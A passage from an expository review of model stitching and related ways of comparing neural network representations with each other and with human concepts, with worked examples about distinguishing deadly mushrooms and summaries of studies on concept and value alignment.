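Suppose B is the reference network. A linear stitching layer can merge or ignore some of A's activations, but it can't restore a distinction that A's early layers have lost. If A's early layers work well with B's later layers, this suggests that A has kept the distinctions B's later layers need for the task. We can think of this as A refining B relative to the task. A's extra distinctions don't raise the penalty, since the stitching layer can discard them.

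Almudévar and Ortega put this in terms of information. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains any information about the right answer that the other lacks. With Y for the right answer, this means

I(B;Y|A) = 0 and I(A;Y|B) = 0

where the first expression is the number of bits that B adds about Y once we know A. Each condition corresponds to a stitch in one direction, so it takes two stitching layers to establish that the networks are equivalent. For example, a network's fifth layer computes its activations from those of the fourth, so the fifth layer is itself a perfect stitching layer in that direction. The reverse may be impossible if the fifth layer discards something. Across thousands of pairs of layers, Almudévar and Ortega often found a large difference between the two directions. For refinement, only the stitch into the reference network is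 needed.

Because real stitching layers have limited power, they replace information with usable information, which is how much a permitted family of predictors can reduce its prediction error by using a representation. If we measure error by the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, the usable information that B has and A lacks is

max(0, error of the best stitched network − error of B)

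This is the stitching penalty in bits, with negative values counted as zero.

However, the penalty can be zero in both directions even when each network has information that the other lacks. Suppose two networks judge whether mushrooms are deadly, half of the mushrooms are deadly, and each network is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Replacing either network with the other doesn't change the average error, so the penalty is zero both ways. But consulting both networks gives 0.21 bits more information about whether a mushroom is deadly than consulting only one.

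Almudévar and Ortega's theorem equates a perfect stitch with no missing information. This holds if B's activations always determine the right answer, but this example shows that it can fail if B makes mistakes. Their version for usable information avoids the problem only because its predictors use one network at a time. A simple precaution is to compare the stitched network's answer with B's on each input. In the example, they would agree on only 82 percent of mushrooms.

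### Distant layers and unfamiliar activations

Most early experiments stitched together corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every pair of layers in all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image classifiers. Each layer stitched well into almost every layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even one near the beginning of the other network. The researchers had expected it to stitch well into only one or two layers at a similar depth. Untrained networks mostly stitched badly, so the stitching layers weren't just learning the task.

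One possible explanation is that late layers keep much more detail about the image than researchers had assumed. Another is that late layers have already separated the categories, and the stitching layer turns each category into some pattern that the receiving network happens to classify correctly. Hernandez and colleagues looked for such patterns by measuring how far the translated activations were from the receiving network's usual ones. The distances tended to be larger than under direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

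Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence that task-loss matching produces unusual activations. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers, and checked whether each measure could identify matching layers. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each measure identified the correct layer.

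| Measure | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Two networks, convolutional | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

Under task-loss matching, a transformer layer usually looked more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally produces. For most pairs of layers, the detectors could completely separate the translated activations from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself with a stitching layer that initially left activations unchanged. Direct matching gave high scores only when the translated activations looked normal.

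Balogh and Jelasity still accept failed task-loss matching as evidence that two representations differ. If a stitch fails even when it can produce strange activations, A probably lacks something B needs. But training may have missed a stitching layer that would have worked, so a failure isn't proof.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits in different ways. Each digit had its own background colour, so either the shape or the colour was enough to identify it. They trained one network to use only the shape, by making the colours random, and the other to use only the colour. When they stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

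The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares, with no digits, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They used the squares to train and test the stitching layer. The stitched network was right 100 percent of the time at every layer, whereas the digit network was right about 99 percent of the time on its own digits.

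They also replaced the front network with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each category. When they stitched the noise into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, the classifier assigned it to the intended category 97 to 100 percent of the time, compared with its 76 percent accuracy on real photographs. They also successfully stitched the front of a network trained on photographs into one trained to recognise birdsong. Stitched at the last layer, the combination sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88 percent accuracy, while the birdsong network had scored 78 percent on birdsong. They could even stitch a digit network to itself so that it called each 0 a 1, each 1 a 2 and so on, especially in later layers.

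These last experiments depart from ordinary stitching because they give the receiving network a new task. The comparison between colour and shape keeps to ordinary stitching, and I think it is the most damaging to the usual interpretation. Colour and shape sort the digits in the test images into identical groups, so colour determined the right answer every time. Stitching therefore didn't get the task wrong, but it is a mistake to infer that the networks make the same distinctions. Only an image with an unexpected colour could reveal the difference.

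Smith and colleagues also found that stitching improved performance at some layers in both directions between the same two networks, and even when they stitched a network to itself. The stitching layer must have been doing some useful processing, so better performance after stitching may not indicate a better representation.

Stitching does not always work well. A network trained on images with altered textures reached only 49 percent accuracy when stitched into the ImageNet classifier, compared with 76 percent for the classifier itself. Smith and colleagues think success depends largely on how clearly the front network separates the categories. Accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the random clusters.

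### Testing inputs that the front network merges

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a fix that is close to a direct test of refinement. For each training image x, they adjust random noise until it becomes an input x′ that A's front represents almost exactly as it represents x. They train the stitching layer so that the stitched network responds to x′ as B does, then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

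A's front produces nearly the same activations for x and x′, so the stitched network has to respond to them in nearly the same way. It has learned B's response to x′, so it will match B's response to x only if B also responds to the two images nearly alike. The score therefore falls when A merges inputs that B separates, but extra distinctions in A don't lower it.

The researchers stitched several front networks into the same image classifier. One front had learned to rely on coloured pixels that gave away the category. In the deep layers, ordinary stitching made this front look highly similar to the classifier, but agreement fell to chance with the new method. Agreement fell much less for a front that differed only in its random starting point. The new method also found differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause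 mistakes). Ordinary stitching had made the two kinds look alike.

The repair works only if the stitching layer learns from B's behaviour. If it learns from the correct labels, x′ gets the same label as x, and B's different response to x′ is never used in training. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check the method against, and that they tested only image classifiers. Two networks may also disagree about artificial images that would never occur in practice, and the method gives this as much weight as a disagreement about poison, which is a problem for anyone who cares about particular distinctions.

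### A distinction the task never needs

For the four mushrooms from the comparison of activations, the full network records size as 2 or −2 and then danger as 1 or −1, while the size-only network records just size, as 1 or −1.

Suppose the task is to sort mushrooms by size, and each network's later layers classify a mushroom as large if its size number is positive. We stitch the full network into the size-only one by halving the first number and dropping the second. We stitch in the other direction by turning 1 into (2, 0) and −1 into (−2, 0). Both stitched networks sort perfectly, so the penalty is zero in both directions, although the size-only network can't distinguish deadly mushrooms from safe ones.

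Direct matching would detect a difference, because the full network never produces (2, 0). But the size of that difference, like the regression scores, depends on how strongly the full network records danger. The invariance-aware method would miss the loss if it compared only final answers, because the full network's answer about size is the same for deadly and safe mushrooms.

One remedy is to choose a task that needs the distinction. If the full network's later layers instead have to classify mushrooms as deadly or not, a stitch from the size-only network can do no better than guessing, and the penalty is 50 percentage points. If the reference network wasn't trained for that task, we can freeze it and train a new final layer, as Almudévar and Ortega did when they switched classifiers from 100 narrow categories to 20 broad ones. This works only if the reference network still represents the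 distinction just before that layer.

A penalty measured by error rate can also understate a rare danger. In the basket of 701 mushrooms, one of them deadly, a stitched network that calls every mushroom safe is wrong only 0.14 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues note that the penalty has the same units as whatever loss we choose, so we could measure it in meals, counting a poisoning as 1,000 lost meals. If the front half had no information about danger, the stitched network could then do no better than leave the whole basket, a penalty of 700 meals compared with a network that can pick out the deadly mushroom.

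Even with the right task and stakes, the result depends on the test images. A network that detects only red caps could stitch perfectly into one that recognises deadly species, unless someone knows to include deadly mushrooms with white caps.

A person with several goals might need several tasks. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two networks that are functionally similar for a detailed task are also similar for any task whose answers follow from the detailed answers. For example, networks that are similar at classifying mushrooms as tasty, bland or deadly are also similar at avoiding poison and at choosing what to serve at a feast. The proof applies only to exact similarity. A network that is almost as good as another at classifying mushrooms could make all its mistakes on the deadly ones. Even exact similarity on these categories would not guarantee similarity on distinctions within one of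 them.

The result also depends on which layer is stitched. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects and stitched it into a classifier with ten categories, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The first half of its layers worked about as well as the classifier's own, but the later layers did not. Stitching at an early layer can therefore detect a distinction that the network loses before it produces an answer.

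## Human categories and those of AI models

Stitching requires access to the inside of both systems, so it can't be used when the reference model is a person's. Researchers instead infer people's categories from how they sort things, rate the similarity of two things, or pick the odd one out of three. They then look for the same categories in an AI model's activations or mistakes.

### Birds, fruit and furniture

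In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For each model, they took the items' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the items inside the model) and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort them into as many clusters as there were human categories.

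They compared the clusters with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, the chance-corrected measure on which model A scored 0.44 for the mushrooms. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on distinctions within a category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". The rank correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that best separated the categories tended to match the typicality ratings less well.

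This test can't detect refinement. If two partitions have the same number of cells, one refines the other only if they are identical. A model can therefore score badly even if, with a few more clusters, each cluster would fit inside a human category.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people, at the expense of nuance. They give each set of categories a cost:

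cost = I(item; category) + average squared distance from an item to its category's centre

The first term is the number of bits that the category gives about the item. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. But k-means chooses clusters to make the second term small, and the distances come from the model's own embeddings. Both put the human categories at a disadvantage, so the result is weak evidence about how people represent birds.

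### The odd one out

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues asked 473 people to pick the odd one out of three images, and checked whether vision models would pick the same one. Some sets of three came from widely different categories, some from a single category, and some tested the boundary between categories.

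They then fitted the models to human judgements in three steps:

1. Take a large vision model and train a linear map (with a constant added) on its representations, so that they predict people's choices in an existing collection of odd-one-out judgements.
2. Use the result as a teacher, which supplies simulated human judgements for a much larger set of images.
3. Train other vision models to match the teacher's judgements, including how uncertain it is, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

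The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would give 33 percent. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Images from | Before fitting | After fitting | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| A single category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Either side of a boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

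Like the language models, the vision models were best at telling one category from another, but they were poor at the broadest relations. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background. Fitting moved lizards closer to other animals. It also made the models uncertain about the same images as people. For widely different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

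The fitted models were also often more accurate. When they learned new categories from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that vision models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

None of this directly tests whether a model keeps the distinctions people make, because a model can place lizards near plants and still never confuse the two. Fitting also tends to pull together images from the same everyday category, which could make differences within that category harder to use.

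### Confusions on a human hierarchy

A classifier's mistakes also provide a clue to its categories. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) imagine two classifiers with almost the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other for books. To detect such differences, they measure how often two systems give the same wrong answer on items both get wrong, corrected for chance. On distorted photographs, this agreement tended to be higher between two people or between two models than between a person and a model.

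Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, compare a model's doubts with a hierarchy that people have already written down. They worked through an image classifier with 100 classes, such as "shark", which the data set groups into 20 broader categories, such as "fish". For each image, they add up the classifier's probabilities for the classes in each category and calculate how much uncertainty disappears:

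abstraction match = H(class) − H(category) = H(class | category)

The second equality holds because the class determines the category. The match is therefore a conditional entropy, computed from the model's probabilities. It measures how much of the model's uncertainty is between classes in the same human category.

In their example, the classifier splits its probability roughly 60/20/20 between three classes for each of three images. I assume that "shark" gets the 60 percent in the second row.

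| Classes | Doubt about class | Doubt about category | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three species of tree | 1.37 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits | 29% |
| Three from unrelated categories | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 0% |

The classifier's predictions are equally uncertain for all three images, but for the first, the uncertainty is only about which kind of tree it shows. The second is harder to judge because sharks are fish and the other two animals are mammals, but all three look alike in images 32 pixels wide. The fault may therefore lie in using a biological hierarchy for a visual task.

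Across the test set, the classifier's predictions fell within a single class or category for nearly half of the images, but these images accounted for only 18 percent of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from images where its predictions were spread over at least four unrelated concepts. It did best on people, where 74 percent of its uncertainty between babies, boys, girls, men and women disappeared when those classes were grouped as "people".

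The doubt that remains at the category level matters more than the match for preserving a person's categories, because extra doubt between species of tree does no harm to someone who only cares about trees. The method reveals little when a model is confident, and it depends on having a good hierarchy. The training data can also lack a distinction that the hierarchy contains. When Boggust and colleagues showed medical coding experts a set of hospital records, the experts worried because so many of the records had codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions. A model trained on those codes might never learn to distinguish the specific diseases.

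### Agreement without a shared representation

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, distinguish divergence, a difference in judgements, from misalignment, a difference in representations. Early astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the universe and those who put the earth there predicted very similar positions for the planets in the sky, so someone who compared only those predictions would have concluded that the two sides agreed.

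More evidence doesn't always reveal the difference between two models. The stars look the same size all year. One side explained this by the earth being at the centre, and the other by the stars being very far away. The phases of Venus were more useful because the two models predicted different ones. Alice's and Bob's models of the wood were a harder case because their predictions matched for every possible observation.

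In an earlier version of the paper, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) applied this to language models. Developers train these models on how people rate the models' answers, which reduces divergence. If the training removes the answers that would have revealed a different representation, the misalignment may remain and become harder to detect. This possibility is a reason not to rely on agreement alone, but it isn't evidence that any particular model is misaligned.

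### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a machine can't reliably learn what people value without knowing which concepts they are using. In the paper's example, a pedestrian passes a bakery and buys coffee at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building, which the pedestrian thinks is locked. A machine that doesn't take this belief into account might conclude that the pedestrian prefers fast food.

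The usual method of inferring values from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for rewards that would explain someone's actions. It normally assumes that the person plans with an accurate model of the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards R and the person's own model T̃ together:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They tested this on simulated walkers in three small mazes, each with two goals and some passages that were easy to miss. They varied which goal the walker preferred and whether it noticed the passages, and measured which preference each method inferred. In the hardest case, the walker could reach its preferred goal without using a passage in only one of the mazes. The usual method inferred the wrong preference for this walker with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

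The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 percent correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the usual method's, although each correlation is based on only four cases.

They also give a bound on how much performance a machine can lose by ignoring the person's model:

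loss ≤ γ · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The mismatch is the largest total difference between the two models' probabilities for the next state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the mismatch is 0.1, the loss can be up to nine times the largest reward for a single step. This is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of how much a machine usually loses.

In the bakery example, the machine's model refines the pedestrian's by also separating locked buildings from unlocked ones, yet the machine still gets the pedestrian's values wrong. A lookup table from the machine's states to the pedestrian's must exist, but the machine has to find the right one. The joint method had an easy version of this problem because the researchers specified which feature a walker might overlook.

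Rane, Bruna and colleagues make the argument more generally in *Concept Alignment* (2024). Young children often think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult might both want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair. This shows that a shared value can be useless without a shared concept, but the two sides may not need identical concepts. The adult can judge both the height and the volume of the juice, and so can predict which glass the child will choose.

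### Learning moral judgements from similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a system with more human-like representations learns values more easily. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Some people rated how similar each pair of actions was, and others rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities.

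A simple learning program then tried to choose actions with high ratings. It predicted each action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using a fixed table of similarities. The experiment varied which of 20 language models supplied the table. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to measure how human-like each table was, and the correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

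The program had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions, with ten options on each turn. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The table shows the rank correlations between the program's results and the similarity of the model's representations to people's.

| Quality | Average rating while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
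| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like representations correlated with better choices among new actions for every quality except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person. The benefits during learning were smaller, and for morality the number of "bad" choices, those rated below 50, rose slightly as representations became more human-like (a correlation of 0.14). According to the researchers, the extra bad choices had ratings just below 50, while choices with ratings near 0 became rarer.

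A control experiment replaced the table of people's similarity ratings with one based on the length of each description. On new actions, the program then averaged a morality rating of 52 and made 438 bad choices, compared with 71 and 18 when it used people's ratings. The representation clearly matters, but description length is a very weak baseline.

The language models differ in many ways besides their similarity to people, so a correlation across 20 of them can't isolate the cause. In a better test, the researchers blended each model's table with the human one, and the results improved for every model. But people may rate stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar partly because both are wrong, in which case the human table already contains some of the moral information that the program has to learn. This problem is worse in the paper's simulations, where the researchers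 computed the similarities directly from the moral scores.

The task is also very different from most decisions with serious consequences. The actions include refusing to buy a coat without a hood and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. All the raters were English speakers in the United States.

### Evidence that current models are close enough

Some of the same experiments support the view that AI models already capture human concepts well enough. Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models choose among the actions by reading the descriptions. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and the worst averaged 2.9. Yet the similarity ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the nine, correlated with people's at only 0.40 and 0.36. Among the chat models, similarity to people correlated at just 0.1 with the average rating of their choices. A low similarity score evidently doesn't prevent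 a capable model from making choices that people approve of.

Perhaps the best evidence from 2025 comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher model, which matched people's odd-one-out choices 61.7 percent of the time. Because people differ in their choices, the highest possible score was 66.7 percent. The researchers built the teacher by applying a linear map to an existing model's representations. A linear map can't add distinctions, so the existing model must already have had the ones it needed. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues' corrected scores also showed that vision and language models increasingly agree about which items are close together, although that study didn't compare the models with people.

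Shani and colleagues' low typicality scores are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because a model's answers may rank a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin even if the distances between its embeddings don't. Their method also requires access to embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

However, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better ordinary vision models but did substantially worse than the fitted ones. Newer models may have closed this gap. The evidence that models have most of the necessary distinctions is fairly good for familiar objects and everyday moral judgements, but much weaker for unfamiliar cases, which these tests hardly include.

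### Rare distinctions in averaged scores

Suppose a model sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories of roughly equal size as people do, except that it put one poisonous item among the foods. Its adjusted mutual information with the human categories would still be above 0.99.

Odd-one-out tests rarely compare any particular pair of objects. The collection that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to train the teacher has 1,854 objects, so a random set of three contains a given pair about once in 570,000 draws. It also has only one picture of each object, so the answers cannot show whether people distinguish two examples of the same kind.

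Human similarity judgements may be the wrong target for such distinctions. People might well say that a deadly mushroom and its edible lookalike are very similar, even though they care a great deal about the difference. A model fitted to those judgements would learn to place the two close together. A hierarchy can have the same fault. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so abstraction alignment with a hierarchy of genera would treat confusing them as relatively harmless.

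Averages over people can hide distinctions too. Oktar and colleagues' 2023 version cites research that found 10 to 30 variants of common concepts in the population. "Safe to eat" means something different to someone with a nut allergy, and an average over 20 raters may not reflect that difference.

A more direct approach is to list the confusions that would be costly and test each one:

expected cost = Σ P(true kind i, answer j) × cost(i, j)

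This can penalize calling a deadly mushroom safe much more than calling a safe one deadly. But someone has to know which confusions to list, and it takes many examples of the rare kind. To be 95 percent confident that a model calls fewer than one in a thousand deadly mushrooms safe, we would have to test it on about 3,000 deadly mushrooms and see no mistakes. If only one mushroom in 701 is deadly, we would have to pick about 2.1 million mushrooms at random to find that many.
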